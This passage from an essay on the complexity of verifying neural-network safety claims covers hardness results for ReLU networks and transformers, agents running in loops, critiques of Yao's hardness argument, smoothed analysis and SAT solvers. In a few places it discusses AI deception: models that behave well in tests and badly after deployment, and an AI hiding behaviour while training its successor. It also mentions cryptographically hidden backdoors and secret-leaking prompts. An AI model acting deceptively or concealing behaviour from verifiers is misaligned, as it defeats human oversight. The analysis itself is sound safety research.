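The theorem depends heavily on its assumption of exact fractions. The added network uses a constant ε that shrinks quickly as the formula grows. For a formula with eight clauses on three variables, the paper's definition makes ε equal to 4⁻¹²⁸, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. The construction has to distinguish 1/4 from 1/4 − ε, but standard double-precision numbers near 1/4 are about 10⁻¹⁷ apart. A real network with one 32-bit input would have only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. The width-4 theorem shows that narrowness alone cannot guarantee efficient verification in exact arithmetic, but it implies little about any narrow network that somebody might run.

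The four-ReLU-per-clause network does not have this weakness. Its coefficients are simple fractions, each extra false clause lowers the largest output by 1/3, and the number of cases is huge because the network has many inputs.

### Approximate answers

It is NP-hard to estimate a network's largest output to within any factor closer to 1 than 7/8. This matters because many safety claims have some slack, so a rough estimate might be enough to verify them. The proof uses the network built from a 3SAT formula. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment makes more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses true. The network's maximum is *m*/3 if the formula is satisfiable and barely more than 7/8 of that if it is of the second kind, so an estimate within such a factor would tell the two apart.

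Approximating the maximum of these networks to within a factor of 7/8 is easy if each clause uses three different variables. A random assignment makes such a clause true with probability 7/8, so the maximum lies between 7*m*/24 and *m*/3, whatever the formula.

For other networks, even a rough approximation is hard to compute. Froese and colleagues consider networks with one output, at least one hidden layer and allowed inputs described by linear inequalities. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm approximates the maximum output of such networks within any multiplicative factor, because their constructions make it hard to tell whether the maximum is positive. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of ten, or a million, of the true maximum would be 0 when the maximum is 0 and positive when it is positive, so it would settle the question.

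This result depends on where zero lies. Adding 1,000 to both a network's output and the threshold it is compared with doesn't change which inputs cross the threshold, but it makes an approximation within a factor of two very easy to achieve. For a developer who can accept a fixed absolute error, the relevant result comes from Bournez and colleagues. They build a width-3 network whose output on a valid code is the number of clauses that the encoded assignment makes false, which is between 0 and *m*. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest output over the valid codes with an error of at most a fixed fraction of *m*, if that fraction is below one sixteenth. At width 4, approximation is also hard over all inputs between 0 and 1.

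Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds can be very loose. On the eight-clause network, it allows all three literal ReLUs of every clause to reach 1/2 while every clause ReLU stays at 0. This gives a bound of 8, when the true maximum is 7/3, so it returns "unknown" for the claim that the maximum is at most 2.5. Better methods would give a tighter bound here, but if P and NP differ, every fast method that never underestimates the maximum gives a bound far too high on some network.

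### How the form of the claim sets the class

So far the claims have had the form "for every input, the output stays within a limit". Small changes to this form can make the problem easier or harder for the same networks. With one hidden layer, deciding whether the output never exceeds 0 is coNP-complete, but deciding whether it is exactly 0 everywhere takes only polynomial time, as Froese and colleagues note. With two hidden layers, the second question is also coNP-hard, because passing the output of a one-hidden-layer network through another ReLU gives a two-hidden-layer network that is 0 everywhere exactly when the original output is never positive.

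Adding "there exists" after "for all" usually makes a claim harder. An example is the claim that for every fault in a plant, there is an operator command that brings the output back below a limit. A single bad input is enough to refute a claim that uses only "for all", but refuting this one requires naming a fault and showing that no command works, which is itself a "for all" claim.

Complexity theorists sort such claims into levels of the polynomial hierarchy by how many times they alternate between "for all" and "there exists". NP and coNP form the first level. Claims of the form "for all, there exists" belong to Π₂, a class on the second level, if both choices are short and the final check is quick. Most researchers believe Π₂ is strictly larger than coNP.

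A natural example is a network trained to take a 3SAT formula, coded in zeros and ones, and output "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A user would want to know that it never outputs "satisfiable" wrongly. This means that for every formula the network classifies as "satisfiable", there exists an assignment that makes the formula true.

The claim that a network is never wrong when it says "satisfiable" is complete for Π₂. A standard Π₂-complete problem asks, for a 3SAT formula with variables in two groups *x* and *y*, whether every setting of *x* has some setting of *y* that makes the formula true. Given such a formula, we can build a network that accepts an input exactly when it consists of that formula plus clauses that fix each *x* variable as true or false. The network is small because it only has to compare its input with a template. Each formula it accepts corresponds to one setting of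 *x*, and is satisfiable exactly when some setting of *y* makes the original formula true for that *x*. The network is therefore never wrong when it says "satisfiable" if and only if the answer to the original problem is yes.

Claims about proportions are also hard to check exactly. For width-3 networks and valid codes, Bournez and colleagues show that deciding whether more than half of the inputs give the output 0 is complete for PP, the class of majority questions, which contains both NP and coNP. Counting the inputs that give 0 is complete for #P, the corresponding counting class. These theorems concern exact answers, but a random sample can often estimate a proportion well enough for practical purposes.

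The wording of a claim does not always reveal its complexity class, because a quantifier can sometimes be eliminated. "Every real number is the output for some input" has the form "for all, there exists", but Froese and colleagues prove that deciding it is only NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They show that the biases do not affect the answer. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. An input with a positive output and another with a negative output can therefore be scaled to reach every number, so these two inputs serve as a certificate. For two or more outputs, they suspect that the problem is Π₂-complete, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

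## Transformers, long inputs and systems that run in a loop

The feedforward networks in these hardness proofs take inputs of a fixed size, whereas a language model can read a text of ten tokens (words or parts of words) or a million. Unless the length is limited, a claim about every possible text covers infinitely many texts, and verification can be undecidable even for transformers with very few layers.

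### Finding a text that the model accepts

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a position code, which records the token's place in the text. Its layers update these lists by attention. For each position, an attention head scores the positions in the text and averages their contents, giving more weight to higher scores. Theorists often study hard attention, in which only the positions with the top score count. Working language models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. An encoder is a transformer that reads the whole text at once, and in the results below it accepts or rejects the text.

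*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Verifying a safety claim is the complementary problem of showing that an encoder accepts no unsafe text. Suppose an encoder screens messages and must never accept one in which a key lacks a value directly after it. We can build a check for this rule into the encoder to get a new encoder that accepts exactly those messages that break the rule and that the original accepts. The original is safe if the new encoder accepts nothing.

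The satisfiability problem is undecidable for encoders with hard attention and position codes that include, for position *i*, both *i* and the sum 0 + 1 + … + *i*. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A program that tries every text in order of length will eventually find a bad one if one exists. If none exists, the program runs forever, and no other program can recognise every such case.

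The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles may go side by side and which may go one above the other. The player lays a row of one tile, then a row of two, then three, and so on. The first tile must be a given start tile, and the player wins by completing a row that ends in a given final tile. No algorithm can tell which puzzles are winnable, because successive rows can record a Turing machine's tape at successive steps, with rules that let the final tile be placed only if the machine halts.

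A text can list the tiles row by row. If we count positions from 0, row *r* begins at position 0 + 1 + … + *r*, which is why the position codes contain these sums. Two layers use them to work out each tile's row and column. A third layer has one head that attends to the previous tile, one that attends to the next tile, and one that attends to the tile *r* + 1 places ahead, which is in the same column of the next row. For example, the tile at position 4 is the middle one of row 2, and its neighbour in row 3 is at position 7. Small feedforward networks check the rules for each tile, and a fourth layer combines the results. The encoder accepts exactly the texts that describe a winning layout.

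This rules out methods that are fully automatic, sound and complete. As Sälzer and colleagues point out, it does not rule out incomplete methods, and all the transformer verifiers that existed when they wrote were incomplete.

Their proof needs hard attention, and they left open whether softmax changes the answer. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem stays undecidable for softmax encoders with two layers and no position codes. Such an encoder can only react to how often each token occurs, but it can test polynomial equations in these counts. For example, it could accept exactly the texts in which *x*² = 2*y*² + 1, where *x* is the number of a's and *y* the number of b's. The text "aaabb" passes, because 9 = 8 + 1. Deciding whether such an encoder accepts any text means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole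 numbers, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can do for all equations. Attention computes averages, so in a text of *n* tokens the encoder may have to distinguish values that differ by as little as 1/*n*². Its arithmetic therefore has to become more precise as texts get longer.

### Limits on precision and length

With a fixed number of bits per number, the problem is decidable again. Such an encoder has too few values to distinguish all the positions in a very long text, so some stretch can be removed without changing the answer. For encoders with repeating position codes, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that if any text is accepted, then so is one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so a verifier can stop searching at that length. This is still a very long search, and the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-width encoders with arbitrary position codes.

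A limit on the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, and the complexity class depends on how the limit is written in the query. For encoders at least as expressive as those in the tiling proof, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is in binary. In unary, a limit of one million takes a million strokes to write, so a bad text is at most about as long as the query and can serve as a short certificate. In binary, the same limit takes 20 digits and a limit of a trillion takes only 40, so a bad text can be exponentially longer than the query. The encoder and the texts are the same in both cases, but complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the query.

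*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) establishes the highest complexity class so far for fixed-precision transformers. In the transformers used for the hardness proof, each position attends to a single earlier position, the most recent if scores tie. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it can require an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is just as hard.

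The proof uses a transformer that accepts a text only if it contains a correct counter, such as "0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a #" and so on up to 1111. At each "#", the transformer looks back to the previous "#" and checks that the counter has gone up by one. A transformer whose size is polynomial in *n* can therefore enforce a row of 2ⁿ entries. It can also compare each entry with the most recent one that has the same counter value, which is in the same column of the previous row, so it can check a tiling 2ⁿ tiles wide. Bergsträßer and colleagues used this method to build small transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for *n* = 10.

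This does not contradict the exponential bound of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, whose encoders let every position attend to the whole text. If every head breaks ties by picking the earliest position instead of the most recent, the problem is back in NEXPTIME.

### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

The NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE results would hold even if P equaled NP. Both classes contain every problem solvable in exponential time, and by the time hierarchy theorem some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. For EXPSPACE-hard problems, even polynomial memory is provably not enough, so no proof system can have a short proof for every safe transformer of this kind. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that every algorithm needs doubly exponential time, but that claim depends on standard conjectures.

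| Length of text | Arithmetic and attention | Deciding whether a bad text exists | Does the lower bound need a conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | precision grows with the text | undecidable | no |
| unlimited | fixed precision, hard attention to one earlier position | EXPSPACE-complete | no |
| unlimited | fixed width, attention to the whole text, any position codes | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | no |
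| limit in binary | hard attention, rich position codes | NEXPTIME-complete | no |
| limit in unary | hard attention, rich position codes | NP-complete | yes |

In every case that needs no conjecture, a bad text can be exponentially longer than the query, or even longer. If texts are short compared with the query, only the conditional result applies.

### Which case fits a deployed model

A deployed language model has finitely many weights, fixed-width arithmetic and a limited context window. At 20 bits per token, a full window of a million tokens takes up 2 × 10⁷ bits. The trillion parameters of a model like Kimi K2 take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about 800,000 times as many. A bad prompt is therefore a short certificate that the model is unsafe, and one run of the model confirms it. This puts the claim that no prompt causes bad output in coNP, as long as the model reads only one window of text.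 The problem could still be called NEXPTIME-complete if the window limit were written in binary, but that label would be misleading for a model so much larger than any text it can process.

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study whether any prompt up to a given length makes a text-generating model reveal protected information, where a fast program judges each output. They prove that certifying that no prompt leaks is coNP-complete when output is deterministic and length limits are given in unary. To prove hardness, they construct a model that prints a secret exactly when the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment of a logical formula. Very little of this result is specific to leaks, since membership in coNP requires only that the model and the judge run in polynomial time.

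Random sampling of tokens can raise the complexity of verification. The claim that no prompt ever leaks stays in coNP, because one leaking run refutes it. The claim that no prompt leaks with probability above 1% is complete for coNP^PP, a class believed to be larger, in which the verifier also gets immediate answers to majority questions. Refuting this claim requires showing that some prompt leaks more than 1% of the time, and deciding that exactly means counting all the random choices that lead to a leak. If every violating prompt exceeds the cutoff by a clear margin, repeated sampling is enough to check whether a given prompt violates the claim.

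Feng and Stiller also found a kind of transformer that is easy to certify. Suppose a single attention head computes a weighted average of values *v* with positive weights *b*, and the model leaks if the average exceeds a threshold *t*. This happens exactly when the sum of *b*(*v* − *t*) over all tokens is positive. If each term depends only on its own token and position, a verifier can find the worst text by choosing the token with the largest term at each position. The method still works if earlier layers attend only to short stretches of text. With two layers that each attend to the whole text, certification is coNP-complete again, even with one head per layer. Frontier models have many such layers, so the method does not apply to them.

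Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem finite, but the specification must also fix the order of the calculations because, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note, floating-point addition can give different results in different orders. Feng and Stiller saw this effect when they tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set on each of 48 pairs of a planted secret and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. The secret leaked in 31 pairs when the prompts ran in groups of eight and in 30 when they ran one at a time. A proof about one way of running the model would not automatically cover the other.

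### Systems that run in a loop

A model that writes out intermediate steps can use its own text as working memory. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) concludes that transformers allowed unlimited intermediate steps are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to softmax attention, using position codes that record relative distance. Neither result applies to a model that has to stop when its context window is full.

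An AI agent can get around that limit by saving notes to files and reading them back in a new context. If the number of calls to the model is fixed in advance and not too large, the record of a bad run is still short enough to serve as a certificate. A record of a thousand calls, each with a full million-token context, takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, far less than the trillion-parameter model. If the agent runs indefinitely with a fixed memory about the size of the model, deciding whether it can ever reach an unsafe state is in PSPACE, because a verifier can follow a run while storing only the current state. If the memory can grow without limit, the problem can become undecidable.

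The effect of the number of steps is clearest in a much smaller system. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network with at most four ReLUs per layer that takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. Engineers face the same setup when a neural controller steers a machine over many control steps. The problem is to decide whether any starting point in a given region leads to a target region, such as the set of unsafe states. This is NP-complete if the step limit is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. Estimating the worst output to within an error of less than 1/4 is equally hard in each case.

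The network stores a Turing machine's tape much as the one-input network stored an assignment, using the base-4 digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The tape "101" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To move past the first symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which gives 7/16, the code for "01". One of the four numbers is a warning flag that rises above 0 and stays there once the machine reads an invalid digit.

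The harder results, like the width-4 theorem for a single input, depend on exact arithmetic. Every shift of the tape multiplies any rounding error by 4, and a double-precision number holds only about 26 base-4 digits. Four 64-bit numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ combined states, so the question is decidable in principle. This objection is weaker for an agent with files, because it stores its memory outside the network and does not need ever finer precision. Bournez and colleagues expect that the NEXPTIME and undecidable cases do not arise for networks that never increase the distance between inputs, but they have not proved it, and their theorem does not cover attention.

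### Rice's theorem and one finite system

Rice's theorem extends the halting argument about containing a superintelligence to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of a program's description. Gumbau Mezquita notes that such a property, for example having at most 100 states, is decidable. The theorem also applies only to a family of systems that includes every possible program. This excludes transformers with a fixed context window, because each of them always stops and has finitely many prompts, so a single algorithm can give the right answer for all of them by trying every prompt. Rice's theorem also does not explain why encoder satisfiability is undecidable. Those encoders always stop too, and the problem is undecidable because there are infinitely many possible input texts.

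Gumbau Mezquita also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some safe systems cannot be proved safe. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This limit does not apply to claims about a finite set of prompts, because a record of the model's run on every prompt proves any such claim that is true. But that record can be impractically long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

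Hasan's argument from Kolmogorov complexity fails for a similar reason, as the proof of its theorem shows. Suppose that, for arbitrarily large *n*, a formal theory could prove that some specific record complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*. A program could then search through all proofs until it found such a proof, and print the record. The program needs only the theory's rules and the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits to write when *n* is a million. For large *n*, the program would therefore describe the record in far fewer than *n* bits, which contradicts the proof that the record's complexity is above *n*.

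The contradiction comes only from the claim about complexity. For example, a policy might require every answer to be shorter than 100 characters, and a record might contain a million random characters of input and the answer "No". No theory of modest size can prove that this record is highly complex, but anyone can prove that it complies by counting the answer's two characters. More generally, if a program can check whether a record complies, a log of that check is a proof, however complex the record is. The same holds for a model with a trillion parameters. A claim about the model already lists every parameter, so a proof does not have to compress them.

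## From all networks to one trained network

Premise 3 of the argument from hardness is that verification is infeasible for the models that developers are building. This premise needs a separate argument, because the theorems behind premise 2 concern collections of networks with no limit on size, whereas a developer wants to verify a single network.

### One network has one answer

A complexity class describes how the required computation grows over networks of every size, so verification would still be coNP-hard if it were easy for every network below a trillion parameters and became hard only above that size. The theorems don't establish the size at which verification becomes hard.

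For one network and one claim, a trivial program can print the right answer, even if we require the program to be sound. Suppose a network is safe, and a program stores a copy of the network and the claim. The program returns "holds" when a query matches the copy and "unknown" otherwise. It is sound, fast and right about this network, but it is useless because nobody knows that it is sound until somebody has shown by other means that the network is safe. The developer needs to establish that single fact, and complexity classes do not measure how hard that is.

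An appendix to Yao's paper defines the verification cost of a single policy as the size of the smallest circuit that correctly determines whether that policy is safe. That circuit only has to output a constant, so the cost is close to zero for every policy, safe or unsafe. Yao then states that for some policies the cost grows exponentially with the number of input bits, which is false under this definition. A workable definition would require one circuit that classifies every policy in a family, but a lower bound on that circuit's size would not apply to any one policy.

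The conjecture that NP and coNP differ likewise implies that the shortest safety proofs grow faster than any polynomial along some sequence of ever larger networks, but it does not rule out a two-page proof for the one network a developer cares about. Verifying the two-ReLU network is an instance of the same coNP-complete problem as verifying the worst networks, yet its safety proof has only two cases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) makes the same point about detecting backdoor triggers, a problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, noting that even a complete problem "may still have easy instances".

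Premise 3 could still be true, but the support for it has to come from facts about trained models and about the methods available.

### The worst input and the worst network

In this debate, "worst case" can refer to inputs or to networks. A universal claim about a model holds only if even the worst input, the most dangerous prompt, produces acceptable output. Worst-case hardness concerns the worst network, and means that no efficient verifier is right about every network.

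The worst case over inputs is separate from the worst case over networks. For the two-ReLU network, the claim that *y* ≤ 1 covers the worst inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the output is exactly 1, and the proof is still easy. A network that encodes a very difficult formula is among the hardest to verify, but anyone can estimate how often a random input pushes its output above a threshold by running it a few thousand times. So a person who demands safety on every input doesn't have to solve the problem of verifying every network.

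Yao's paper shifts from one meaning of "worst case" to the other. It defines safety by the worst input, but its hardness proof builds a special policy from a logical formula, and so considers the worst network.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice, using the example of Quicksort. In the worst case, this sorting algorithm needs a number of steps quadratic in the length of the list, but programmers use it anyway because they seldom meet such lists. Yao answers that AI is different because highly capable systems seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". The analogy fails here because the input to a verifier is a network together with a specification. The counterpart of a list that slows Quicksort is therefore a network that is hard to verify, whereas the edge cases Yao describes are inputs to the network.

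Yao gives three further reasons. A more capable system will find rare failures that a weaker one would miss. A single failure could be an existential catastrophe. And a deceptive system may behave well in tests and badly after deployment, or may change its surroundings until it faces situations unlike any in its training. These are good reasons to distrust an average over inputs, and they support the universal claim in premise 1. A proof that covers every allowed input also covers the inputs that a clever system would look for, provided the specification allows the new situations as inputs. But these reasons have no bearing on how long such a proof would be or would take to find.

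The claim about edge cases helps the verifier in one respect. If capable systems are good at finding the inputs on which they fail, developers can use a similar system to search for those inputs before release. Each bad input it finds is a short certificate that the network is unsafe, which settles a query. The difficult queries are those where no bad input exists, or where one exists but nobody can find it.

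### Could something select the hard networks?

Yao's defence reaches premise 3 only if some process picks hard networks out of all possible networks. The best candidate is an adversary who supplies the network. A regulator who commits to verifying every submitted model does face the worst-case network, since an applicant with something to hide can choose what to submit. Wurm reports a proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in a network so that detecting it is as hard as breaking the cryptography.

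A regulator can respond by refusing any model submitted without a checkable proof of safety. An adversary then gains nothing by hiding a fault, but the regulator will also refuse honest applicants whose models are safe if nobody can prove it. Checking a proof also takes the regulator far less work than finding one would.

An AI system that helps to train its successor could act as the adversary. This version of Yao's point about deception does concern the choice of network. The argument assumes that the system has something to hide and can steer training precisely enough to hide it. Yao offers no evidence that a system could steer training that precisely.

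Ordinary training is a weaker candidate for producing networks that are hard to verify, because it adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on data and does not optimise for difficulty of verification. It could still produce such networks if capable models have to carry out computations that are hard to analyse. Yao's assumption about how expressive these systems are does not settle this, because it concerns the values the parameters could take, not the values training finds.

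A better argument holds the model fixed and varies the claim. Suppose that a language model can reliably evaluate logical formulas written in its prompt. For a given formula with 300 variables, the claim that no assignment added to the prompt makes the model answer "true" holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Verifying the claim is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Each formula that the model can evaluate gives another such claim, even if no adversary has tampered with the model.

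However, these queries are not usually safety claims. One would be a safety claim only if the bad behaviour depended on a hard formula and on nothing easier. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions whenever the user supplies a formula and values that satisfy it. The user could supply an easy formula such as "*a* or *b*", so a single prompt would refute the claim that no prompt obtains the instructions. Competence at hard computations makes some claims about a model hard to verify, but whether these include the claims that matter for safety depends on how the model uses that competence.

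### Noise on every weight

Another objection to premise 3 is that hard networks might be rare exceptions. The hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, and if the difficulty depended on exact coincidences among those weights, a network trained from a random start would almost never have it. Smoothed analysis can test this idea. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice, although it is very slow on contrived ones.

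Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to ReLU networks. Every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, when the original values lie between −1 and 1. The noisy values are then rounded to a fixed number of binary digits, while the set of allowed inputs and the threshold stay the same. Soltanalian proved that, even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every base network, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third, and few researchers expect it to contain NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

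The proof uses the network with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum output drops by 1/3 for each clause that has to be false. It applies this network to two kinds of formulas, those that are satisfiable and those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard by Håstad's theorem. For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the network's maximum is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if it is of the other kind. A threshold of 1,900 is therefore at least 100 away from the maximum in both cases.

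The noise acts on as many as 84,000 weights and biases in this network, so tiny disturbances add up. Soltanalian's estimates imply that they change the output by at most about 54 on average, for any input. Because the disturbances are independent, their total typically stays within 1 of its average. The noise is therefore very unlikely to move the maximum across the threshold.

The margin still exceeds the typical noise in longer formulas because both grow in proportion to the number of clauses. With *m* clauses, the margin is *m*/60 and the average disturbance is at most about *m*/110. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most *e*^(−*m*/8). If a fast verifier for noisy networks existed, a programmer could turn a formula into a network, add the noise and run the verifier to find out which kind of formula it was. This would be an efficient randomised algorithm for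 an NP-hard problem.

A gap of fixed size would not survive the noise. Many hardness proofs have to distinguish formulas with no false clause from formulas with just one, and in the clause network this changes the maximum by 1/3 however long the formula is. Soltanalian illustrated the difference numerically with up to 128 copies of an eight-clause formula. When every copy contributed to the gap, the noise level at which the answer was guaranteed to survive half the time stayed close to 0.0011. When only one copy contributed, that level fell from 0.0012 with one copy to 0.0000085 with 128. Some hard networks are therefore atypical. For example, the single-input network with four ReLUs per layer, which depends on constants as small as 10⁻⁷⁷, would lose its structure under far less noise than this.

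Adding noise to a worst-case network is still a poor model of training. An adversary chooses the starting network and the noise changes it only slightly, whereas training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit the data. Soltanalian writes that the theorem "does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard". It does not rule out fast verification of networks with few inputs, networks in which few ReLUs can switch within the allowed inputs, or networks whose training has produced comfortable margins. The theorem refutes the suggestion that a little randomness makes every network easy to verify, but it does not directly support premise 3.

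Wurm compares this theorem with a harder problem, in which an adversary chooses the disturbance. An attacker could do this by flipping bits in the memory that holds the weights. Deciding whether some choice of parameters within given narrow ranges leads to a bad output is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers believe this class is larger than NP. Wurm's result holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed. The problem is hard because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown signal. A proof about one trained network avoids this problem, but it stops applying if the stored weights change.

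### What SAT solvers suggest

The best-studied example of a hard problem with many easy instances is SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. Most of these formulas come from checking hardware and software. The solvers guess the value of a variable and work out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they add a clause ruling out the combination of guesses that caused it.

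The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas. In 2010, Spence and Van Gelder used combinatorial designs to construct small formulas that took solvers orders of magnitude longer than other formulas of similar size. Mikša and Nordström later proved in *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas* that these formulas need exponentially long proofs in resolution, the proof system on which the solvers rely. The pigeonhole formulas, which state that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with no two sharing a hole, are another well-known case.

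Formulas from industry are not necessarily easy to solve either. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues took 766 hardware circuits and generated formulas to test whether each circuit could reach a bad state at a given step, for up to 100 steps. They then fitted curves to the solving times of a modern solver and of an older kind that does not learn clauses.

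| Growth of solving time | Circuits, modern solver | Circuits, no clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 333 | 169 |
| polynomial, but faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| exponential | 148 | 236 |
| unclassified | 17 | 89 |

The modern solver's time grew exponentially for about a fifth of the circuits. These growth rates are statistical fits over a limited range, and they can depend on details that look trivial. For one circuit, solving time grew exponentially over odd numbers of steps and linearly over even ones.

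Researchers have tried for decades to explain which formulas are easy. Zhang and colleagues checked three popular explanations: the ratio of clauses to variables, treewidth (a measure of how far a formula's connections are from forming a tree) and community structure (the tendency of variables to form loosely connected clusters). All three took similar values for the circuits with linear growth and those with exponential growth, so none of them explained the difference. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) also shows that SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with strong community structure.

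*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) offers a newer explanation. It cuts an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks, attaches to each cut a summary of everything the later chunks need from the earlier ones, and calls the sequence of summaries a proofdoor. If the summaries are short, the chunks are simple and each line of a summary depends on only a few lines of the previous one, then the formula has a short proof that an idealised solver can find in polynomial time.

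The experiments support this explanation, with gaps. Zhang and colleagues computed one type of proofdoor for 60 of the circuits with linear growth. The solver had built up the summaries step by step in 41 of them and had not in 7, and the check ran out of time in the other 12. For circuits with exponential growth, the check ran out of time in 24 of 28 cases, leaving few completed cases for comparing the two groups. Shuffling the easy formulas gave a clearer result. Randomly reordering the clauses and their literals, and occasionally swapping a variable with its negation, leaves a formula logically the same apart from the swaps, but it increased solving times by 738% on average. How easy a formula is to solve therefore depends partly on how it is written and where the solver starts. A complete theory is impossible, because Singh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every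 family of formulas, whether the family has proofs of polynomial length.

It is unclear whether trained networks have the structure that helps SAT solvers. Li and colleagues suspect that this structure comes from human engineering. People build systems out of modules that contain smaller modules, and the formulas that describe those systems have the same nested structure. Nobody arranges a trained network's weights this way, and there seem to be no published measurements of proofdoors or community structure for verification queries about trained networks.

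The layered structure of a feedforward network gives some reason for hope. Later layers depend on the input only through the current layer's outputs, so the layers form a natural sequence of chunks. A verifier that passes bounds from layer to layer already uses those bounds as summaries. Interval arithmetic keeps only two numbers for each unit, and where that crude summary is accurate enough, the proof is about as short as possible.

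Accurate summaries may have to be far longer. Each unit usually receives signals from every unit in the previous layer, so a summary may have to record how thousands of values vary together. Interval arithmetic loses this kind of information even in the two-ReLU network.

Frontier models are also much larger than anything in the SAT record. A formula with only one variable for each parameter of Kimi K2 would have a trillion variables, tens of thousands of times as many as the large industrial formulas that solvers handle. A real translation would need many variables per parameter to represent the arithmetic. Even a solver whose running time grew only linearly would take far longer on such a formula than on the industrial ones.

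## Networks trained to be verified, and how large they get

Premise 3 is that verification is infeasible for models as developers now build them. A developer who wants a proof can instead train a network to be easy to verify. This works for small networks because of how branch and bound uses computing time.

### Branch and bound on a two-pixel image

Consider an image with two pixels, whose brightness values are *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4. A small classifier computes a margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label:

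margin = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 6 × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.1)

The margin for this image is 0.8, so the classifier labels it correctly. The claim to verify is that the margin stays positive when each pixel changes by at most 0.1, meaning *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.

The verifier starts with interval arithmetic. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. To find the highest value, it does the opposite.

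| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| first ReLU | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| second ReLU | 0 | 0.1 |
| margin | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 6 × 0.1 = −0.1, so interval arithmetic returns "unknown". As with the earlier two-ReLU network, the bound combines extreme values that no single input produces together.

The table also shows where the difficulty lies. The first sum is always positive, so its ReLU is on for every allowed input. The second sum can have either sign, so its ReLU is undecided. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a general procedure that includes many earlier verifiers as special cases. Applied to this claim, it runs as follows:

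1. Run the network on some allowed inputs. A negative margin would refute the claim, but (0.7, 0.5), for example, gives 0.3.
2. Pick an undecided ReLU and make two subproblems, one with the ReLU off and one with it on.
3. Bound the margin in each. With the second ReLU off, the margin is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at least 0.5. With it on, the margin is 6.6 − 4*x*₁ − 7*x*₂, which is at least 0.3.
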